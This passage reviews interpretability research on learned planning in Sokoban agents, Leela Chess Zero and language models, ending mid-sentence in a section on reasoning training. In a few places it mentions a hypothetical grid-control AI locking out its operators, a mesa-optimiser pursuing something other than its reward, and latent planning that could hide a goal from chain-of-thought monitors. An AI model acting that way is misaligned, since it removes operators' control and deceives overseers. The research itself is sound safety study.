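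A typical level in these experiments has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight floor. A program generates the levels at random, so a network can't memorise solutions. Sokoban has several features that make planning worthwhile, including simple rules, a huge number of situations, and actions whose results appear much later.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 of these levels. It got a reward for finishing a level and a smaller one for each box it put on a target. They didn't build in a world model or a search procedure, but they gave the network a memory laid out like the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. The network ran its three layers three times before every move.

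After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 percent of new levels. A large feedforward network solved 96 percent, so it failed four times as often. An earlier system with a built-in model for simulating the results of its moves solved 84 percent.

Guez and colleagues used only the network's behaviour to judge whether it planned. They argue that a definition based on a network's internal workings would exclude one that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and make good use of extra time.

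The network did well on the first two. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven, compared with 34 percent for the system that had a built-in model. When it trained on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the ones it had practised. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points.

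Making the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. It improved without further training, so it meets the thinking-time criterion. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory wasn't laid out like the board, didn't improve with the extra time.

Garfinkel had said he would change his mind about trained networks if they did dramatically better with more time to think, and a 5 percent improvement isn't dramatic. But the test may understate how much the network depends on time. The network's memory carries over from one step to the next, so it can keep working on a level while it walks to the first box, and standing still only adds to the time it already has. A proper search still gains much more from extra time. On the hardest levels, a larger version of the network solved 80 percent in under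 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94 percent in ten hours.

Good results don't show whether the network simulates anything. It might instead have learned many rules of thumb, such as never pushing a box into an empty corner, and might need a few extra steps to apply them all.

### Reading the network's plans and changing them

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, examines the internals of a network of the same design to try to settle this question. Under its definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is close to simulation-guided choice, and the three parts can be tested separately.

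Bush and colleagues began by looking for the plans. They guessed that the network would track, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never, depending on what the network does during the rest of the level.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that extract information from a network's activations. Each probe had only 160 adjustable values, so it was unlikely to be solving the puzzle by itself. The probes still predicted the network's later moves far better than similar probes given only the board. Giving a probe information from the neighbouring squares too hardly helped, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at the matching place in its memory.

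The probes' predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed routes from the boxes to the targets. Some routes had gaps or mistakes, but most amounted to a plan for solving the level.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from watching these arrows change. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network begins with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it changes which target a box is going to. Bush and colleagues also made the network stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, and the arrows became steadily better predictions of what it went on to do. The evidence for evaluation is the weakest part of the case, because someone chose the examples, and a plan can become more settled without any evaluation.

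The third part of the test was a causal intervention. The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. On the squares of the short route, they added the activation pattern that the probes decoded as "never". On the first square of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that leads along it. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the routes were for the player, and in another 200 they were for a box. For comparison, the researchers also added random patterns of similar strength.

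| Layer changed | Player's route: probe's pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe's pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The interventions worked very well on the player's route and less well on the box's route, which is arguably more important because the puzzle is about the boxes. The random patterns varied a lot in how well they worked, but on average they did much worse. The experiment shows that these activations help determine where the network goes, which the probes alone couldn't establish. It doesn't show that a plan would last by itself once planted, because Bush and colleagues had to add the "never" pattern at every step.

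The researchers also saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million training steps. Copies with more readable plans also gained more from standing still for five steps, which fits the idea that extra time helps by improving the plan. But the interventions are better evidence, because any two things that improve during training will tend to rise together.

### How the network builds a route

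Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of this design makes its plans. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. They found that 59 of these channels, which they call path channels, hold the plan. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it to the right. Researchers can therefore read the plan from the channels without training a probe.

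Suppose a box has to go four squares to the right and then two squares down to reach a target. The network finds the route roughly as follows:

1. The network's first layers put small activations next to the box and next to the target.
2. Learned weights copy an activation in a "box right" channel one square further to the right, which is where the push would take the box. Other weights work backwards from the target in the same way. Where a route can't continue straight, weaker weights pass the activation to the channel for another direction, so the route turns.
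3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it, so a route that reaches a dead end fades and another can replace it.
4. At each square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the strongest one wins.

The weights in the second step represent how each push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a world model, though nobody designed them to. The network also has separate channels for moves more than about ten steps away, which lets it plan to push one box right from a square now and another down from the same square later without the two plans interfering.

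Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account in several ways. They erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute what it could from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Path channels outnumber the others, which could explain part of the difference, but erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

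To test the third step, they collected cases where part of a route had faded next to a negative number, and made that number positive. This stopped the route from fading in about 85 percent of cases for the long-term channels and 49 percent for the short-term ones. They suggest the figure is lower for short-term channels because those also use negative numbers to choose between directions.

Their account also helped them fix a failure. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (counting the outer walls), and it failed on one 40-by-40 level because its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved the level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix says 1.2 worked and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.) They also had to replace the network's final stage, which accepts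 only small boards, with a simple classifier that reads the next move from the network's memory. The fix is good evidence that they understood what the weights do, but it also shows that the network couldn't plan arbitrarily long routes by itself, however much time it had.

In a further experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network off with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. It normally takes short routes only because they are completed first, although training had penalised it for every step. This mismatch between what training rewarded and what the network selects is harmless here, but it is a small, real example of a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory, in which a learned search optimises for something slightly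 different from the reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network settles whether a mesa-optimiser can exist. Whether it does depends on how strictly one reads the definition, which requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. They argue that the path channels work a bit like a value function, a stored estimate of how good each action is. But the activation they found spreads from targets and obstacles, and it isn't obvious that this amounts to an explicit objective.

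The network makes simulation-guided choices, at least in Carlsmith's loose sense. It works out where pushes would take the boxes, drops routes that don't work, and acts on what is left. It also meets the thinking-time criterion, although extra time helps only modestly. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, earlier work found that the network often pauses for a few steps before acting and that its plan changes faster during those pauses, so it may already take some of the time it needs. It doesn't meet the lasting-improvement criterion, because its weights stay fixed. If someone clears its memory and gives it the same level again, it has to rebuild the plan.

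The findings are unlikely to be a fluke of one network, because four others trained from different random starting points developed the same kinds of channels and weights. But some behaviour remains unexplained. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to a second, and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the player slightly can also change the route for no apparent reason.

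### Looking ahead in one forward pass

The Sokoban network can continue a computation from one step to the next, but Garfinkel's doubts were mainly about feedforward networks. The network inside Leela Chess Zero is a better test of those doubts. It is a 15-layer transformer, and without its search program it chooses a move in a single forward pass. It did have a planner to copy, since it was trained on the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela. But this amortisation could work either by recognising patterns on the board or by looking ahead within the network's layers.

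Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the chess network Leela looks ahead, using puzzles with one winning line. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, then checkmates with a rook. Someone who looks only at the first move sees White losing a knight for nothing. To find positions where looking ahead was likely to matter, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not.

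Leela's network processes each of the 64 squares separately, with information passing between them, so researchers can see what it stores for a particular square. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that predicted Leela's second move, the one after the opponent's reply, with 92 percent accuracy while Leela was still choosing its first. A similar probe got only 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the move by itself.

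They then tested whether Leela uses this information. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the original board, but replaced its activations for one square with those from the changed board. Doing this to the square where the second move would land had a large effect in the middle of the network, on average enough to reduce the probability of the right first move from, say, 50 percent to 13 percent. For the most important of the squares with no such role, the equivalent fall would be from 50 percent to about 37 percent.

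One number in the network controls how much information passes from the second move's landing square to the first move's. It is one of about 1.5 million such numbers, but setting it to zero reduced the probability of the right move from 50 percent to 18 percent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues also found parts of the network that pass information between squares connected by a knight, bishop or rook move. When the second move was a rook move, for instance, they blocked the rook parts from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. Such interventions greatly reduced the probability of the right first move in 60 percent of the puzzles. Blocking the parts for other pieces made little difference. This is hard to explain unless the network works out, at least roughly, what the piece will do once it reaches that square.

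All this is good evidence that Leela follows a line of play, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines, as a search would. They also chose puzzles where looking ahead should matter most, so we can infer little from the 92 percent about how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, addressed the first of these gaps and also examined moves further ahead. A probe could find some information about Leela's third and fourth moves, although its accuracy fell with distance and was low for the fourth. The same part of the network links both the second move and later moves to the first, which suggests a general method for looking ahead rather than a separate one for each distance.

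To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela rated two first moves about equally. Disrupting what Leela had stored about the second move in one line often made it more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if the network were comparing the two. Cruz accepts that the results can't rule out very sophisticated pattern matching. But if the patterns include how pieces move and what they could do next, it is unclear how much the distinction between pattern matching and planning matters.

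Leela's network therefore probably makes simulation-guided choices in some positions, but only a few moves deep. Garfinkel had thought that fitting a search into one forward pass would take a huge number of layers, but this network does a little searching with only 15. Like AlphaGo without its tree search, it still fails the thinking-time and lasting-improvement criteria.

### Finding the right move and playing another

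A network can look ahead correctly and still not play the move it finds. Sandmann and colleagues took the activations after each of Leela's layers and passed them to the stage that chooses the move, as though the remaining layers had added nothing. This shows which move Leela would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first after an intermediate layer, but the last layers replaced it with a worse one. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles".

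The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles that Leela got wrong. In 87 percent, the solution involved sacrificing material, and almost half ended in checkmate. In 68 percent, Leela instead played a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. The network has a separate output that estimates who is winning, and in 97 percent of the puzzles this output rated the position after the right move higher than the one after Leela's move.

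When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles, they got similar results, which suggests that the right move hadn't come out on top partway through by luck. A probe could read Leela's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on puzzles that Leela solved, and interfering with the look-ahead still made the right first move less likely. Leela seemed to be looking ahead as usual, with something else overriding the result.

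The researchers suspected that the override came from a learned preference for safe play, which in chess means protecting one's own king and limiting the opponent's threats. Leela's early and middle layers favour attacking moves, and its late layers shift towards caution. To test this explanation, the researchers changed the network's activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, just before the point where the override usually happens. Leela then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

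That figure probably overstates how much of the problem is suppressed look-ahead. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 62 percent of the forgotten ones, but also 34 percent of those it had never got right at any layer. Chess puzzles reward bold moves, so a bolder network will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer. With the change, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues tested these interventions on only one network and don't know exactly how it produces the preference for safety.

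Leela's training rewards agreement with a search program rather than success at puzzles, but it would still have taught Leela the solutions to the forgotten puzzles if those positions had come up. When that search was run on them, it spent an average of 93 percent of its effort on the right move. Leela's cautious habit is probably sensible in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it does harm. Leela also solves the forgotten puzzles when it is given back its search program and enough time to run it.

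In the forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead still makes the right move more likely, but a habit has more influence on the final choice. Leela may therefore plan in Carlsmith's sense in some positions and not in others. This makes it harder to predict what a system will do from a plan found inside it. The electrical grid system might work out that locking out the operators would help town A, but still leave the controls alone out of habit. More worryingly, someone who only watched Leela's moves would conclude that it couldn't solve these puzzles, yet a fairly simple change to its activations makes it solve most of them.

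### From grids to other environments

These experiments show that networks can learn to plan without being given a search procedure, but the conditions were favourable. Sokoban and chess both have fixed rules, and the player can see the whole board. The Sokoban network's designers also gave its memory the same layout as the board, which makes it easy to extend a route one square at a time. The simpler recurrent networks that Guez and colleagues tried had no such layout, and the best of them solved only 74 percent of levels.

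Bush and colleagues recognise this limitation. They found some signs of planning in an agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a feedforward network that plays Sokoban, but say it "remains unanswered" whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tests a more generic agent, a simple recurrent network with no board-shaped memory. The 31 tasks include puzzles, mazes and moving objects with a simulated robot. The network repeats the same block of computation a set number of times before each action. Increasing the repetitions from one to ten improved performance up to tenfold in the harder box-moving and robot tasks.

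The difference was especially large in a puzzle where pressing a switch also flips the switches around it, and the player has to produce a given pattern. On a four-by-five grid, the recurrent network succeeded 72 percent of the time, while a deep feedforward network with about five times as many parameters almost never did. The recurrent network was also usually better than the feedforward networks at tasks that took more steps than any it had been trained on.

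The extra computation seems to help mainly by letting the network work out better actions. Ghugare and colleagues had a network with one repetition collect experience on a box-moving task, which it did badly. They then trained a network with five repetitions on that experience alone. The second network did much better, so most of the benefit didn't come from exploring more effectively.

These results make it more plausible that ordinary recurrent networks learn to use computing time, but they don't show that such networks plan. Ghugare and colleagues trained each network with a fixed number of repetitions and didn't give any trained network more, so they didn't test the thinking-time criterion. They also didn't look for plans inside the networks. The networks may only be working through steps in sequence, as in tracking a ball under moving cups.

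Studies of more open-ended environments are similarly inconclusive. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes small recurrent agents, trained without a world model, that search for food in a simulated landscape. They return to places where they have found food, explore where they are uncertain, and keep track of locations relative to the landscape and not just to themselves. A good memory and a few sensible habits might produce much of this behaviour, though people usually associate it with agents that have a model of the world.

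In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer on navigation-like tasks based on rodent experiments, in which it had to adapt to each new environment from a little experience. The transformer learned a method that matched neither standard planning with a model nor standard learning by habit. It stored the results of intermediate calculations in its memory as it went along and used them when it had to make a decision. This is closer to the lasting-improvement criterion than anything researchers found in the Sokoban and chess networks, because earlier work improves later decisions, but the stored results last only as long as the memory does.

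A fuller test of a generic agent would repeat Bush and colleagues' Sokoban experiments on one of these systems. That would be harder, because Bush and colleagues could guess in advance that a plan would consist of a direction for every square. In a landscape with no squares, or a job such as running a warehouse, researchers would first have to find out how the network represents its future actions. If their probe found nothing, they might only have trained it to detect the wrong thing.

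## Whether language models plan words before writing them

A language model's actions are the words it writes, so researchers know roughly what any plan it makes would be about. If a model is writing a poem, they can check whether its activations represent the rhyme at the end of a line before it starts the line. Such planning is called latent because it happens in the activations and doesn't appear in the output, unlike a plan written out in a chain of thought.

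### What next-word training teaches

Language models get most of their training from predicting the next token in existing text. That sounds short-sighted, but a perfect next-token predictor could still write as though it planned. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the probability of any text $r_1, \dots, r_n$ is a product of next-token probabilities:

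$$P(r_1, \dots, r_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

So if novelists plan their stories, a model that got all of these probabilities right would produce stories that look just as planned.

Critics often reply that small errors add up. A model that gets each token wrong 1 percent of the time has about an 87 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan are more worried that a model may never learn to plan. A model whose errors add up may still have learned a good plan and only made mistakes in carrying it out.

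During training, a model predicts each token after seeing the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. To show how it can go wrong, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle in which several separate paths lead away from a starting point. The model gets a list of one-way connections in random order, together with the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path between them. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 4, and the paths are:

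- 7 → 12 → 30 → 4
- 7 → 55 → 21 → 9

The only hard part is choosing 12 over 55. Working backwards from the goal makes this easy, because only 30 leads to 4 and only 12 leads to 30.

Teacher forcing lets the model learn the rest of the answer without working backwards. When it has to predict 30, the input already includes 12, so it can look up what follows 12 in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, only the choice between 12 and 55 still trains it to work backwards. That choice teaches it very little, because its guess doesn't improve until it gets the whole backward chain right. If the chain has four links and there are ten possible operations at each, the model has 10,000 combinations to search.

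Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and a network of a different design on up to 200,000 of these puzzles, until the networks fitted the training examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, the networks did about as well as choosing a path at random. When started off on a random path, the networks nearly always followed it to the end, whether or not it was the right one. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the failure occurs even with only two short paths.

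The networks did far better when they had to write the path backwards, from goal to start, which shows that they could learn a solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct earlier tokens during training, which makes the cheat impossible. This worked on some of the easier maps, where a network learned the last steps of the path first, but usually the networks couldn't fit the training examples.

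They suspect that story-writing has the same problem. A novel might open with a conflict, then give a backstory, then use the backstory to resolve the conflict. The novelist had to think of the backstory first. But a model in training sees the conflict and the backstory before it has to predict the resolution, so it can learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to set them up. They haven't tested this, and planning is probably easier to learn from ordinary text than from the puzzle. For instance, looking just one word ahead helps a model choose between "a" and "an".

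*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that training a model on its own outputs could add pressure to plan. In this kind of reinforcement learning, nobody corrects the model's first step before it takes the second. A model that starts towards 55 ends up at 9 and gets no reward. That adds pressure to choose the first step well, but it wouldn't necessarily make the backward method easier to find, because the reward would still depend on the same all-or-nothing choice.

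### When a readable word isn't a plan

Hanna and Ameisen argue that training a probe to read a later word from a model's current activations isn't enough to show latent planning. If a model only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its later numbers even though the model wouldn't need to plan anything. Probes can also find information that a model never uses.

They therefore count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that meets two conditions:

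- it causes the model to write that word or idea later (forward planning);
- it also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for it (backward planning).

Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing this representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the model has planned forward. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation probably didn't affect the words in between, as it would have to in backward planning. Backward planning is closer than forward planning to simulation-guided choice, because the model's choice of words depends on where they lead.

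### Rabbit, habit and green

Researchers at Anthropic studied latent planning in poetry in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first study of the subject. The Anthropic researchers asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

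The researchers used a second network to break the model's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write that his hunger was "a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as its last word, since "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". This example therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

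The researchers could also make the model end the line with an unrelated word, "green". Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that this worked only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one.

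Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same opening line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes. In this couplet, at least, the model improvised. The researchers found no feature that represented "habit" in advance and also shaped the words before it. The features for "habit" only had an effect at the end of the line, where the model seemed to combine the sound needed for the rhyme with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab".

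Jacopin tested more small models, four of them with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin added features for a new rhyme word at the line break, the model started its line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme six words later didn't change. Jacopin then replaced everything a model had stored at the line break with what it had stored for an almost identical poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. These models don't keep a usable plan at the line break, though they might keep one elsewhere. Jacopin interprets the results as limiting where the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku applies, not as refuting it.

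### One word ahead and one line ahead

If small models improvise and larger ones plan, size may explain the difference. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on five models from the Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Their simplest task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" as the next word, a model must have already worked out that "accountant" will follow it. All five models were right more than 80 percent of the time when the answer was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest models were always wrong, the next two did better, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80 percent.

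The researchers found "accountant" features that were active before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made the model less likely to write "an" where it had previously done so correctly. Making them five times stronger made it much more likely to write "an" where it had previously failed to. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because models write "a" by default. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze the rest of the network, so the "accountant" features seem to work partly through other features that choose the article.

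A model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, and then it would have nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen doubt this because of a second task, in which the model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". A model is unlikely to store "is 1 dog left" as a single word. The smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so they had worked out the number without using it to choose the verb.

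Couplets are harder because the model has to retain a rhyme for a whole line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time, but it usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first line.

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another poem. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each new line and checked whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to reach than the original line did, but they found no clear difference.

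In a few couplets, though, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a word slightly before writing it, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers added features like these to models that were continuing children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word. So the 14-billion-parameter model seems to plan some short phrases but rarely a whole line.

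### Where models keep the rhyme

Maar and colleagues found more planning than this, and in smaller models. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the average difference between its activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, such as "sick", and lines with another, such as "pain". They then added this difference to the model's activations at a single token while it was writing a couplet. Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without the change. One model, given a line ending in "brick", had originally written about a house that stood for years "enduring every trick". After the change, it wrote "enduring sun and rain" instead.

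The researchers also tested for backward planning. They removed the last word from the second line of a finished couplet and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first, so it had no indication that it was supposed to rhyme. All 23 models still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the line must have been leading towards it. Results were similar when models answered questions. When the researchers pushed a model's answer from "eye" to "heart", the model also became more likely to write "a" and less likely to write "an".

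Both teams tested Qwen-3 models on couplets, so their results shouldn't differ this much. One likely reason is that Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme during their test. These two influences could have hidden a modest effect of the second line's wording. Maar and colleagues removed both, which makes their test more sensitive.

But Maar and colleagues' intervention may have changed how the model read the poem rather than changing a plan. It worked in every model when applied at the last word of the first line, which the model had already read. Changing the activations there may have made the model behave as if the line had ended in "pain". The model might have no stored plan and just look back at that word whenever it needs to.

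Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested which of these happens in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They ran a model on two versions of a line, one ending in "silent doom" and the other in "silent dread", and copied activations from the second run into the first, either at the rhyme word or at the line break. They then checked how often the model's next line rhymed with "dread".

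| Model | New rhyme after changing the rhyme word | New rhyme after changing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. About halfway through its layers, the information that controls the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break. Five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, account for most of this. The other models went back to the rhyme word throughout. (Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but the differences are far too large for that to explain them.)

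Ma and Rui's results also show why Hanna and Ameisen distrust probes, which can detect information that a model isn't using. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme quite well from the activations at the line break, yet changing those activations had almost no effect.

Size can't be the whole explanation either. A model with 70 billion parameters made no use of the line break, while Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by intervening there in a Gemma model with nine billion. Which token a model uses may not matter much for safety in itself, but if a model chooses a word and stores it, researchers have a plan they can find and change. A model that keeps drawing on the prompt instead may have no such plan.

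### Code, routes and stories

Gemma-2-2B may improvise when it writes rhymes but plan when it writes code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. The model put a comma after the name of the list, apparently because it was going to write a "1" eight tokens later to pick out the second item. When the researchers suppressed features for that "1", the model closed the bracket instead and left out the sorting rule. In other places it improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising within one program.

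Some of these cases are less convincing. In a task about a mathematical formula, the researchers traced the plan for a "2" back to the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. The model reads from left to right, so at that point it may not have reached the words specifying what to find. Suppressing a feature can also disrupt an answer for reasons unrelated to planning.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead small models compute. They trained the models themselves, compressed the activations into simple codes, and calculated how much the code for the model's reading of the prompt, $A$, reveals about the code for its state when it writes a later token, $B$:

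$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This quantity is zero if the two are unrelated. In an artificial language with mostly local rules, it fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. When the models had to find a route between two points, it stayed high for later steps. On short routes, the reading of the prompt revealed more about the second step than the first, as one would expect if the models worked backwards from the goal. These models found a correct short route 92 percent of the time after ordinary next-token training, so the failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe isn't inevitable.

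Each route-finding puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy. The model's processing of the prompt revealed 7.6 times as much about the correct route it didn't take as about the decoy on short routes, but only 1.45 times as much on longer ones. The models seem to keep track of alternatives, which is normally part of planning, but the measure can't show that they use this information to choose a route.

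*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives another reason for caution. A probe might identify the route a model rejected even if the model never worked through it, because the network may encode the whole map or because it may be possible to deduce the rejected route from the chosen one. In a test Sion designed to rule out these shortcuts, the probe was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model could still represent the alternative in a way the probe missed, but the evidence that models compare possible futures is still weak.

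Stories are closer to the kind of writing that Bachmann and Nagarajan worried about. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. At the end of each event in a story, they used a probe to predict what type of event would come later: a change within a character, between characters, or in the world of the story. The probe did better than the base rates for at least four events ahead. But when compared with predictors that had only the text so far, it was clearly better only for the next event. So much of the apparent foresight could be what an attentive reader would guess.

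Jung and colleagues also used what the probe had learned to change the stories. One model wrote more or fewer social events as intended, though its stories got somewhat worse. The method didn't work on another model, although the probe had worked about as well on it. Even the successful case isn't strong evidence of a plan, because the researchers intervened on the model at every token, not just once before the event.

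### A by-product that comes in pieces

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models learned, to some extent, to choose the end of a line before writing its beginning, although nobody trained them to do so. Larger models generally do this more. This supports the view that planning can arise as a by-product of training, and it fits Kokotajlo's expectation that networks would start to plan as they got bigger. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of predicting text, because planning is hard to learn.

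However, the models have learned to plan in a piecemeal way. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and for couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that rhymes and answers to questions depend on different parts of the network. A model that can prepare for "accountant" may be unable to prepare for a rhyme. The models' planning looks more like a collection of separate habits, as some view human planning, than one general ability, so it is risky to extrapolate from one task to another. If a model chooses "an" correctly, we can't infer that it would also work out that an electrical grid's operators are about to intervene.

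The planning in these experiments also has no objective beyond the text. The model represents the word "rabbit" because the line has to rhyme, and none of the researchers found it representing what a reader might do afterwards. At most, this is planning in Carlsmith's loose sense, without strategic awareness. Hanna and Ameisen studied latent planning partly because it could let a model pursue a hidden goal without alerting people who read its chain of thought. Such a model would have to maintain its goal over thousands of words about something else, but most of the models in these experiments show little sign of planning even one line of verse.

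That is reassuring about the models researchers have tested, but it may not apply to the strongest ones. Outsiders can change the activations only of open models, and by late 2026 the leading closed models were far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku or any other model in these studies.

The models studied also differ in their training. Maar and colleagues found more planning in models after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B already planned before this training, but less well. Both results fit the idea that training on a model's own outputs encourages planning. But instruction tuning usually also trains the model to imitate good answers, with the same teacher forcing used in its earlier training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from rewarding the model's own outputs.

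## Planning in written reasoning and long tasks

Language models can also plan in text instead of within a single forward pass. Each pass can use the text produced by earlier passes, so a model can write down a possible plan, work out what would go wrong with it, and change it before answering. A model may still be able to plan a long task this way even if it can't plan one line of verse in its activations.

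### How reward leads to checking and revising

Early language models usually wrote a chain of thought only when asked, and they tended to continue after a mistake without correcting it. Imitating published text would produce roughly this behavior, since people usually publish the solution and leave out the false starts.

Developers changed this with reinforcement learning. They give a model a problem whose answer a program can check, have it write several attempts, and score only the final answers. In a common version of this training, the size of the adjustment for attempt $i$ depends on

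$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

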